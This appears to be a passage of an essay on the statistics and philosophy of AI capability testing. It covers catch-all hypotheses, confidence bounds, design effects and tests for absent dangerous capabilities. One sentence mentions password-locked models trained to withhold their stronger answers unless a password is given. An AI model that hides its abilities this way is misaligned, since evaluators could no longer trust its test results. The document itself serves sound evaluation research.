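- So the model succeeded because it has the ability.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is true only if nothing else could explain the success. Ruling out six explanations doesn't show that there are no others.

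When Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, like the moon, he refuted Ptolemy's system, in which the sun and the planets circle the earth. Copernicus's system, in which the earth circles the sun, predicted these phases. Someone who knew only these two systems could have concluded that the earth moves. That conclusion is true, but the phases didn't prove it, because Tycho Brahe had already proposed a system that predicts the same phases, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990) uses this case to show that competing theories seldom cover every possibility.

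### The catch-all

In a discussion that the philosopher Deborah Mayo reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician George Barnard argued that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony later called this entry the catch-all, the hypothesis that the true explanation is none of those listed. With the catch-all, the list covers every possibility, so the probabilities of the hypotheses add up to 100%.

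Nobody knows what the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", predicts. Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". Applying Bayes' theorem requires that probability, and Salmon calls the problem of finding it "utterly intractable", because solving it would mean predicting the future history of science. Savage conceded that the probability is vague, but thought that "something else" is usually so improbable that the vagueness does little harm.

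Savage also gave an example of a question that leaves out possibilities. "What is the melting point of californium?" seems to allow for every answer, but the metal might turn straight into gas, or soften gradually like glass. Similarly, "Which of these conjectures can the model prove?" suggests that the model either can or can't prove each one, but GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 1 in two of four attempts.

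### Why more of the same stops helping

A tester might think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability and a 40% chance that it has only memorized answers, and reserve the other 10% for explanations nobody has thought of. A model with the ability would always solve a new task, and one that has only memorized answers would solve it 5% of the time. Nobody knows how often the model would succeed under an unknown explanation, so the tester assumes the worst case, that it would always succeed.

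| Successes in a row | Capability | Memorization | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 80.6% | 3.2% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 0.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 0.01% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 83.3% | Practically 0% | 16.7% |

Two successes almost eliminate memorization as an explanation. Further successes then change almost nothing, because they are equally probable under the capability and the catch-all. The odds between those two stay at their initial 5 to 1, so the probability of the capability can't rise above five sixths. The catch-all's probability also rises, from 10% to 16.7%, because the probability that memorization loses is divided between the two in the same ratio.

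The ceiling depends on how much probability the tester reserved at the start for explanations nobody has thought of. If the tester gave 1% to this catch-all and 49% to memorization, the ceiling would be 98%. If the tester gave 25% to each, it would be 67%.

A different kind of test can raise the ceiling. If the first tasks were ordinary additions, the tester could ask the model to find the mistake in a worked addition. Whatever else could explain the correct sums may not enable the model to do this. Suppose the tester thinks that half of the catch-all's probability belongs to explanations under which the model would fail, and that a model that can add would certainly pass. A pass is then twice as probable if the model can add, so the odds rise from 5:1 to 10:1, and belief rises to 90.9%. Two further kinds of test, each halving what remains of the catch-all, would raise it to 95.2% and then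 97.6%. Repeating the same new test would add little, because the first pass has already removed the explanations under which the model would fail.

The figure of one half is a judgment about explanations the tester can't describe, so the new figures are no more exact than the original 10%. A pass also strengthens the evidence only if the model had a real chance of failing. If a model with the ability would pass the new test only 80% of the time, a pass raises the odds to 8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

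Thinking of a new explanation can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example: when researchers discover a disease, doctors take it out of the catch-all and list it as a possible cause of their patients' symptoms. Suppose that after three successes someone notices that the names of the test files might reveal the answers, and the tester assigns this explanation 6 of the 10 points reserved for the catch-all. Belief in the capability stays at 83.3%, because the new explanation also predicted the successes. But the tester can now rename the files and rerun the test. If the model was relying on the old names, it has only a 5% chance of succeeding without them, so one more success raises belief in the capability to about 92%.

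This works only if the reserve was large enough. If the file names had deserved 20 points, the tester would have had to start again, because the original reserve was only 10. The philosopher John Earman, who discussed this way of "shaving off" new theories in 1992, was dissatisfied with it because each new theory gets a share of a shrinking reserve, so later theories start with less, however good they are.

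### The best of a bad lot

Testers seldom calculate probabilities like these. More often they compare the explanations they can think of and accept the best one, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the accepted explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". Someone who accepts it must already believe that the true explanation is probably among those compared, and comparing them with each other gives no reason to believe that.

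Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: a prankster is responsible, they are hallucinating and losing their memory, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very improbable, because the list leaves out a much more likely explanation, a mouse.

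Jonah Schupbach replied in 2014 that the inference isn't at fault. *Modus ponens*, the rule that lets people conclude B from "if A then B" and A, can also lead to false conclusions when the premises are false, and nobody considers the rule faulty for that. Dellsén answers that in the cheese example the premises are true, since the noises did occur and the prank is the best of the three explanations, yet the conclusion is improbable. A good inductive rule should make its conclusion probable whenever its premises are true.

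Peter Lipton, the best-known defender of inference to the best explanation, suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing. "There was no break-in" doesn't explain a broken lock and overturned furniture, so almost any story about a break-in would be the better explanation. Lipton also argued that scientists who rank theories reliably must have largely true background beliefs, which they could have acquired only by thinking of true theories in the past. But people can rank theories correctly by the evidence and still get the wrong answer. Before the 1950s, for example, geologists who followed the evidence wrongly favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift.

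A stricter version of the inference is less vulnerable to van Fraassen's objection. In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey (2024) imagines someone who wakes up to a messy kitchen and angrily blames one roommate, without thinking of the other, who is just as likely to have made the mess. Davey requires a justified belief that the explanation is the best of all those that are easily available. Requiring a longer list wouldn't be enough, because an angry person could think of seven explanations and still miss the obvious one. An explanation is easily available if the person would think of it when calmer, could find it in a textbook at hand, or could get it from a physicist standing next to them. General relativity was not easily available to the ancient Greeks, so they didn't have to consider it.

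By this standard, the announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems was unjustified from the start. Asking Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, would have revealed the right explanation. A tester who has asked the relevant experts, read the transcripts and studied how earlier tests went wrong is in a much better position. But a belief can be justified under Davey's rule and still be false.

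In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories just as well as the accepted one. For two centuries, nobody could have listed Einstein's theory of gravity as a rival to Newton's. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing theories too, and calls these unconceived alternatives. The usual reply is that past failures are a poor guide because science now has better methods and instruments and far more people looking for alternatives.

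That reply is weaker for AI testing, a young field in which people often discover a rival explanation only after the result is public. However, many capability claims leave less room for explanations nobody has thought of than a theory of gravity does. It is hard to think of any way a model could produce a new, correct proof without being able to. Claims about how the model did it, or about a general ability such as understanding, leave far more room for such explanations.

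### What a passed test is worth

People who agree that we can't rule out explanations nobody has thought of still disagree about how much support a passed test gives. Popper's corroboration is only a report of how a claim has stood up to severe tests, not a probability. He still thought that someone who has to act should prefer the best-tested theory. Critics object that a report on past tests gives no reason to expect anything about the next case.

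Bayesians who keep a reserve for the catch-all do give a probability, which in the example can't exceed 83.3%. Shimony thought that nobody should assign the catch-all a definite number. Salmon uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem to compare only the listed theories, so nobody has to guess what the catch-all predicts. He points out that a result that both theories make certain leaves the odds between them unchanged. Scientists then need a crucial experiment, whose result is certain under one theory and impossible under the other.

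After three successes in the worked example, the capability is 10,000 times as probable as memorization. If the starting odds of the capability against memorization are 5 to 4, this ratio is the same whether the tester reserves 10% or 99% for the catch-all. But with a 99% reserve, the probability of the capability would be only about 0.6%. Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion with Barnard and Savage, accepted that all such probabilities depend on nothing new turning up. He wrote the probability of something new as ε, a symbol mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard replied that this probability could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

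Mayo objects that a comparison can favour one hypothesis over another without providing evidence for either. In an old statistical example, someone draws one card from a shuffled deck, and it is the ace of clubs. This result is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of clubs as it is if the deck is normal. Whatever the card had been, someone could have made up a hypothesis that fitted it as well. A Bayesian would reject the trick deck because it was so improbable to begin with. Mayo instead objects to the procedure, which would have produced a well-fitting hypothesis even if the deck was normal. The hypothesis that a model can solve exactly the tasks it solved has the same defect, because a hypothesis of this kind could be made up to fit any set of results.

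In Mayo's own approach, severe testing, a result supports a claim only if the result would very probably have been less favorable had the claim been false. The tester considers one possible error at a time. If the model had only memorized answers, it would have had a 99.99% chance of failing at least one of the three tasks, so the claim "it has not merely memorized the answers" has passed a severe test. The claim "it has the ability" has not, because the tasks had little chance of exposing the other ways it could be false. Under this approach, the tester doesn't need a complete list of hypotheses, but can draw conclusions only about the errors that the tests were likely to expose.

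The approaches lead to different decisions. Suppose a company gains $1 million by releasing a product if the model has the ability and loses $8 million if it doesn't. Releasing the product is worthwhile only if the probability that the model has the ability is above 8/9, or about 88.9%.

| Approach | Conclusion after three successes | Release the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | The capability claim is the best-tested one available | Yes, if the company has to act on one of the claims |
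| Bayesian with a 10% reserve | The probability of the ability is 83.3% | No, but yes after one pass on a different kind of test (90.9%) |
| Salmon's comparison | The ability is 10,000 times as probable as memorization | The ratio doesn't settle it |
| Mayo's severe testing | The model has not merely memorized the answers | Not until tests have probed the other likely errors |

The Bayesian answer is the only one that takes the size of the loss into account, but it depends on the reserve, which is a guess. If the company had reserved 5% and given memorization 45%, the ceiling would be 90.9% and the company would release the product at once. A list of the errors the tests could have caught doesn't depend on that guess, so people with different reserves can all use it.

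Barnard and Lindley had a similar disagreement about comparing results from different tests. Barnard argued that two probabilities of one third are not comparable if each assumes a different list of hypotheses. Lindley answered that a third is a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1 in either case. Barnard replied that this makes sense only if the assumptions are true, which the bettor doesn't know. If two companies each report 95% confidence in their models and only one has considered contamination, readers shouldn't give the two figures the same weight.

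### Look-up tables and small gaps

Tests that look only at a model's answers can never rule out every alternative explanation, including those nobody has thought of. A program that only stored a table of the testers' questions and the model's answers would have produced exactly the same results, but it couldn't answer any other question.

Nobody thinks a real model is such a table, but the reasons for rejecting the idea don't come from the test results. One reason is that whoever built the table would have had to know the questions in advance. If testers pick 20 questions at random after the model is finished, a table that covers half of all possible questions has about a one in a million chance of covering all 20. Random questions therefore rule out tables with large gaps. But a table that lacks one question in a million would pass a test of 1,000 random questions 99.9% of the time.

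Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that the problem remains even for small programs, which addresses the objection that a table with such small gaps would be too big to fit inside a model. They assume black-box testing, in which the tester can ask questions and see whether the answers are right but can't look inside the model. Each question is a string of n binary digits, so there are 2ⁿ questions. A model is any program that a circuit of limited size can compute, and the tester wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ questions the model gets wrong.

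Let T be the number of questions the tester may ask and M the largest error the tester will accept in the count. The theorem covers cases in which

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ ÷ 4

In these cases, no method of testing can estimate the number of failures to within M with a probability of at least two thirds for every model in the class. This includes methods that choose each question in the light of earlier answers. The proof compares a perfect model with models that fail on one hidden block of questions:

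1. Toss a fair coin. On heads, the model answers everything correctly. On tails, it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive questions, starting at a random place, and answers the rest correctly.
2. As long as every answer is correct, the tester learns nothing that could guide the choice of the next question. The questions might as well be fixed in advance, and the chance that any of them lands in the hidden block is at most a quarter.
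3. So even if the block exists, the tester sees a perfect record at least three quarters of the time, and must give the same estimate as for a perfect model.
4. An estimate of M failures or fewer is more than M too low if the block exists, and a higher one is more than M too high if it doesn't. Testers who guess that there is no block are wrong with a probability of at least ½ × ¾ = ⅜, and those who guess that there is one do no better.

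Three eighths is more than a third, so no method reaches two thirds. The faulty models are small because they need only two extra comparisons, to check whether a question comes after the start of the block and before its end.

The claim that a model can add any two numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 covers about 1.1 trillion pairs, each 40 binary digits long. With a million questions, a tester can't reliably tell a model that never fails from one that fails on about 275,000 pairs, or 0.000025% of them. Even with 275 billion questions, which would take almost nine years at 1,000 per second, the tester can't reliably tell a model that never fails from one that fails on a single pair. The theorem holds only for long enough inputs, and Wu and colleagues don't say how long, so this example is an illustration, though the counting in the proof does work at 40 digits.

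A million correct answers can fail to identify a program, even one that takes only a few hundred binary digits to write down. Each correct answer rules out only the blocks that contain that question, and a block could start in about a trillion places.

A failure rate of 0.000025% matters little unless a single failure would be a disaster or someone is looking for the failures, as KataGo's attackers were. Someone testing questions at random would need about 12 million to have a 95% chance of hitting the block of 275,000. An attacker with a hint about where the block is might need very few.

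### Averages are easier

A tester can estimate a model's average performance without assuming anything about how the model works, by drawing questions at random from the mix that the claim is about. A hidden block of 275,000 failures barely changes the average, so missing it has little effect on the estimate.

Models often have to work in many settings, for example in hospitals, schools and call centres, each with its own mix of questions. Wu and colleagues show that if the settings have nothing in common, the number of test questions has to grow in proportion to the number of settings. If they overlap, one shared pool of questions can serve them all. The tester draws from the pool and gives each result more weight for a setting where that question is common and less for one where it is rare. The number of questions needed is then at most proportional to

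(1 + V) × log(m ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

where m is the number of settings, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance that any estimate misses by more than ε. V, the χ²-radius, measures how badly the best shared pool fits the setting that it fits worst. If all the settings have the same mix of questions, V is 0.

Suppose 1,000 settings each use a different half of the same pool of questions, in equal proportions. V is then at most 1. With δ at 5%, the formula gives about seven times as many questions as for a single setting, whereas settings with nothing in common would need roughly 1,000 times as many. Wu and colleagues also prove that the number must grow with V for a broad class of testing methods, so the formula can't be much improved for those methods.

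These guarantees assume that the tester knows the settings in advance. If people start using the model in a setting nobody listed, the old estimates aren't guaranteed to hold there, so the tester again needs a catch-all, this time for uses nobody has thought of.

### What could justify assuming structure

The impossibility result applies to a class of models that includes every small program. A few questions may be enough if the tester knows that the model belongs to a narrower class, such as the parity functions that Wu and colleagues give as an example. A parity function computes whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of binary digits is odd or even.

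Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. One of them must use a position that the other ignores, so changing the digit there changes only one function's answer. Strings that differ only in that digit therefore form pairs, and the functions agree on exactly one string in each pair. If the tester knows that the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has only about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random questions. For strings of 40 digits, the tester can then identify the function with certainty by asking 40 questions, each a string with a single 1 in a different position. Each answer shows whether the function uses that position.

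The same 40 answers would prove almost nothing about a model that might be any small program. The conclusion depends on the model's structure, which the tester has to know from some source other than the answers. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) argues that testers can test what a program should do only by relying on assumptions that black-box tests can't verify. They can conclude more if they have knowledge from other sources, such as reading the code.

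For a language model, that knowledge could come from how people built the system. If the model passes every addition to an ordinary calculator program, engineers can check the program's code, and testers only have to test whether the model correctly calls the program and copies the result. These steps can still go wrong, as they did for the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on adding all pairs of numbers below 100 and found evidence that the models place numbers along a spiral and add by rotating it. Such a mechanism makes an isolated block of failures less likely, though it doesn't explain every answer, and other parts of the network could still interfere. A mathematical proof about the network would be stronger evidence. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of networks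 for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had only a few hundred units, while leading language models are many millions of times larger.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out exceptions, because a rule with one block of exceptions is nearly as simple as the rule by itself. Any particular block is very improbable, but a block could start in about a trillion places, so the probability that there is one somewhere need not be small. Our estimate of that probability depends on experience with similar models. For ordinary arithmetic, that experience is fairly reassuring. Bie and colleagues found that errors become more common as numbers get longer, a pattern that random questions of each length would reveal.

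Experience with a model is less reassuring when somebody has a reason to hide a behaviour. A tester who sent a million ordinary prompts to one of the password-locked models that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained would almost certainly never have typed the password, so they would have seen only the model's weaker answers.

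## Calculating what a set of results can bound

No finite test can rule out a rare, hidden failure. But if the tasks are a random sample from the family that the claim is about, and the results are independent, a tester can calculate a confidence bound on the model's success rate. This is a limit from a method that is right in a stated share of uses, usually 95%.

### The bound after a perfect record

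Suppose a model solves 20 tasks out of 20. A model that solves 80% of the family would do this only 1.2% of the time, so a rate of 80% is hard to believe. A model that solves 90% would do it 12% of the time, so 90% is quite possible. To find a dividing line, let p be the success rate. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ, and the tester looks for the rate that makes this chance 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

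For 20 tasks this gives 86.1%. Any lower rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time, so the tester reports with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 86.1%.

If the model fails some of the tasks, the tester looks for the rate at which the chance of doing at least this well is 5%. For 99 successes in 100 tasks, that means adding the chance of 100 successes to the chance of exactly 99:

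p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p⁹⁹ × (1 − p) = 0.05

The solution is 95.3%. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this exact method in 1934. When a model never succeeds, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on its success rate.

| Result | 95% confidence bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | At least 86.1% |
| 100 of 100 | At least 97.0% |
| 99 of 100 | At least 95.3% |
| 98 of 100 | At least 93.8% |
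| 299 of 299 | At least 99.0% |
| 0 of 50 | At most 5.8% |

One failure in 100 tasks refutes the claim that the model always succeeds, but it lowers the bound on the success rate by less than two percentage points. A tester can make up for a failure by running more tasks. Supporting a rate of at least 99% takes 299 tasks with no failures, 473 with one failure or 628 with two.

The 95% means that testers who always calculate bounds this way will report a bound that is too high at most 5% of the time, whatever the true success rates of their models. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of a success rate above 86.1%, because that chance also depends on what the tester believed before the test. After 20 successes, a Bayesian who had thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would be 95% sure that the rate was above 86.7%, which is almost the same bound. A Bayesian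 with a good reason to expect a weak model would get a lower one.

These bounds are one-sided. Many published results give a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After 20 successes in 20 tasks, the lower end of that interval is 83.2%. Both kinds of bound are valid, but a reader can't compare two bounds without knowing which method produced each.

### The rule of three

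For large n, 0.05^(1/n) is very close to 1 − 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if something never happens in n independent trials, its rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 50 trials this approximation gives 6%, while the exact bound is 5.8%. For 100 trials it gives 3%, while the exact bound is 2.95%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule of three to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A surgeon who has operated on 30 patients without a complication has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 10%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing that zero events do not mean zero risk, in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. It is easy to make the same mistake when a model fails every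 attempt. Chang (2026) points out in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* that no finite run of failures justifies saying that the probability of success is zero.

The rule also gives the number of trials a tester needs to show that a rate is below some limit. If no events occur, that number is about 3 divided by the limit, or 300 trials for 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 300,000 for 0.001%.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

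Suppose a tester has only 20 tasks, runs the model five times on each, and gets 100 successes. The formula gives 97.0% for 100 independent successes, but these are not independent, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. The standard correction is the design effect:

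design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts per task. With five attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 results are worth about 33 independent trials. Thirty-three successes in 33 trials give a bound of 91.3%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against treating that last step as exact, because the design effect corrects the spread of an average, while the exact bound assumes a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from task to task. For the 20 tasks with a correlation of 0.5, this model gives 93.6%. The rule of thumb was too pessimistic here, but its result was much closer to 93.6% than the 97.0% obtained by ignoring the correlation.

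Both calculations need a value for the correlation, which can't be estimated from a perfect record because every attempt had the same result. A cautious tester can avoid assuming a value by counting tasks instead of attempts. The model solved all 20 tasks on all five attempts, so with 95% confidence it would do the same on at least 86.1% of such tasks. The same bound applies to its success rate per attempt, which can't be lower than the share of tasks it solves on all five.

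Mixing up tasks and attempts can make a published result impossible to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

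Results on different tasks can also be correlated, for example when testers write the tasks from one template or ask ten questions about the same passage. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 3.4, so a test of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

An AI agent's trials can depend on one another in a further way. *CogArena* (2026) puts agents through psychology experiments. An agent that controls a web browser keeps a history of its own actions and readily settles into repeating one strategy, which makes its successive trials more alike than a human participant's. Allowing for this dependence changed 5.5% of the grades from 920 statistical tests but left the ranking of the models unchanged. Dependence doesn't always overturn a conclusion, but a tester has to check whether it does.

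### Error bars since 2024

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought much of this statistics to language-model testing. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger, unseen set, so a score is only an estimate of how the model would do on that set. The basic error bar for a success rate p̂ measured on n questions uses the standard error:

standard error = √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) ÷ n)

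and runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Miller adds a correction for clusters of related questions, and Anthropic's summary of the work reports that it can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. An error bar three times as wide is what a tester would get from a ninth as many independent questions.

The basic formula fails on small tests and near-perfect scores. If a model solves 20 of 20 tasks, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a success rate of 100% with no margin of error. For 99 of 100, it gives a range from 97.0% to 101.0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) made this their main reply to Miller in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals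 contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Miller's correction also gave incorrect coverage on small tests with clustered questions.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the approximate Wilson interval, and consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson intervals, along with Bayesian Jeffreys intervals. This is good advice for a typical score, where an interval should be narrow and right about 95% of the time on average, but it is less good for a safety claim. After 20 successes in 20, the one-sided Wilson bound is 88.1%, but a model with a true rate of 88% would produce that record 7.8% of the time. This section uses the exact bound because it keeps the chance of error at or below 5% for every true rate.

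Other work has made Miller's methods easier to apply. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that computes clustered standard errors and compares many models; its makers don't claim to introduce new statistical methods. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends his comparison of two models on the same questions to any number of models. Yet according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks ran any statistical test, and companies often publish error bars without saying what they represent.

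### Tasks that don't represent the job

A bound applies only to the mix of tasks from which the tester sampled. Suppose a model solves 100 of 100 short bookkeeping tasks, but 30% of a company's bookkeeping tasks are long. The test shows that the model can probably do at least 97.0% of the short tasks, but it doesn't measure how the model does on long ones. If the model fails all the long tasks, its success rate on the whole job could be as low as 0.70 × 97.0%, or about 68%. A tester who doesn't know what share of the work the test covers can't calculate a bound for the whole job.

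Kaur measured how similar the requests for harmful content in two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are to what people ask chatbots. On a common measure of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 when compared with each other and about 0.06 when compared with 9,089 real user queries. The gap doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad, because the real queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmark prompts may still resemble those of attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

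Reporting only the best of several runs also invalidates the calculation, because the reported run is no longer a random sample of what the model does.

### Testing for the absence of a capability

Regulators and developers often want to know that a model can't do something dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* (2026), turn this into a question about a rate. The tester first chooses a threshold, p₀, and then tests the hypothesis that the model's success rate is p₀ or more:

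1. Run n independent attempts and count the successes, k.
2. Calculate the chance of k or fewer successes if the success rate were exactly p₀.
3. If that chance is 5% or less, conclude that the rate is below p₀.

No successes in 299 attempts is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate is below 1%. No successes in 50 attempts is not enough, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 50 times in a row 60.5% of the time. A test of 50 attempts therefore can't support the conclusion even if the model can't do the task at all.

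A test is underpowered when it has little chance of establishing something that is true. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited reports that models lacked a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims. The models may well have lacked those capabilities, but the tests were too small to show it.

Even 299 attempts may be too few in practice, because a model fails the test if it succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 74% chance of passing. If the tester instead plans 473 attempts and allows one success, its chance of passing rises to 92%, while the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true rate is at the threshold stays just under 5%.

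Here, "absent" means only "below the threshold" with the testers' elicitation and harness. A 1% threshold would be dangerously high for an ability that someone could try to use thousands of times.

### Several capabilities at once

Suppose a developer tests for ten dangerous capabilities, with 299 attempts at each, and the model's true success rate on each is exactly the 1% threshold. Each test has almost a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the capability is absent. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives this wrong result is about 40%.

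The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the ten then gets 0.5%, and the number of attempts without a success has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.005

which takes 528 attempts for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction for capability tests, along with a less strict one based on a method of Simes.

The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of reforms in statistics, includes simulated studies with 20 outcomes. Without correction, the chance of at least one false finding was 64.4%. The Bonferroni correction kept that chance near 5%, but when three of the effects were real, studies using it detected only about 1.3 of them on average.

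A tester can also look for many things in the same set of conversations. If 1,000 conversations contain none of ten listed kinds of harm, Colombi and colleagues give an upper bound on the rate of the most common of them of

ln(10 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 0.53%

where the rule of three gives 0.30% for one kind of harm considered by itself. If three of the ten kinds do appear, it is tempting to correct only for the other seven. Colombi and colleagues warn against this, because the data chose those seven, and the bound would then be wrong more often than 5% of the time.

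The correction is unnecessary if the developer will release the model only when all ten tests indicate that the capability is absent. If a model has one capability at the threshold, that capability's test will wrongly indicate its absence less than 5% of the time, so 299 attempts per capability are enough to keep the chance of wrongly releasing such a model below 5%. The correction matters when people report or act on the ten results separately.

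### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester plans 299 attempts and sees one success. Because one success in 473 attempts also meets the 1% threshold, the tester runs another 174 and sees no more successes. The result looks as good as if the tester had planned 473 attempts from the start, but a model with a 1% success rate now has two ways to pass. It has no successes in the first 299 attempts 5.0% of the time, and it has one success there and none in the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the total chance of error is 7.6%. Each further extension would add to that chance, and a tester who kept extending the test indefinitely would eventually get a passing result from a model exactly at the threshold.

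One solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance. Another is to use a method that allows for repeated looks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After every attempt, the tester updates a likelihood ratio between two success rates, for example 0.1% and 1%:

- A failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, in favour of the lower rate.
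- A success multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1.

In a simple version, the tester stops when the ratio reaches 20 and concludes that the rate is below 1%. The ratio starts at 1, and if the true rate is 1% or more, its expected value never rises above 1. If the ratio reached 20 more than one time in 20, its expected value at the stopping point would exceed 1, so the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results.

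A model that never succeeds reaches 20 after 332 attempts. That is more than the 299 attempts of the least demanding fixed test, but if the model succeeds once, the tester can continue and reach 20 after 587 attempts in total. The fixed test that also tolerates one success needs 473 attempts, so 332 is 30% fewer. Wald's full version has a second limit, at which the tester stops and gives up on the conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

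Testers are also applying sequential methods to ordinary benchmarks. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, argue that testers should stop once they have enough data for the decision at hand. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calculate a range for a model's score that is valid at every step, and use the records of earlier models to choose the questions that will narrow it fastest. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that a method allowing testers to stop at any time is less likely to detect a real effect, at any given sample size, than a fixed test planned for that size.

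### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

Many safety tests count harmful answers. One harmful answer is always stronger evidence than a run with none when the claim is that a model never gives harmful answers, but Kaur shows that this is not true of claims about rates.

The calculation compares two possible rates of harmful answers, p and half of p, because developers often claim to have halved a rate. With n independent prompts, the likelihood ratios in favour of the higher rate are:

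- for a clean sheet, [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ
- for exactly one harmful answer, 2 × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds for or against a claim, and three bits multiply them by eight. The table gives the results for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If the behaviour never occurs in the test, the evidence always favours the lower rate.

| Rates compared | Clean sheet (bits) | One harmful answer (bits) | Second figure ÷ first | Rate that one harmful answer favours |
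|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 | 2.77 | 0.73 | Lower |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 1.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 | Lower |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.7 | Higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.038 | 0.963 | 25.7 | Higher |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.004 | 0.996 | 265.6 | Higher |

In the first row, one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%. At 1%, the tester would expect 5.2 harmful answers and would see exactly one only 2.8% of the time. At 0.5%, the tester would expect 2.6 and would see exactly one 19.3% of the time. Seeing exactly one is therefore 6.8 times as likely at the lower rate, and seeing none would be 13.7 times as likely.

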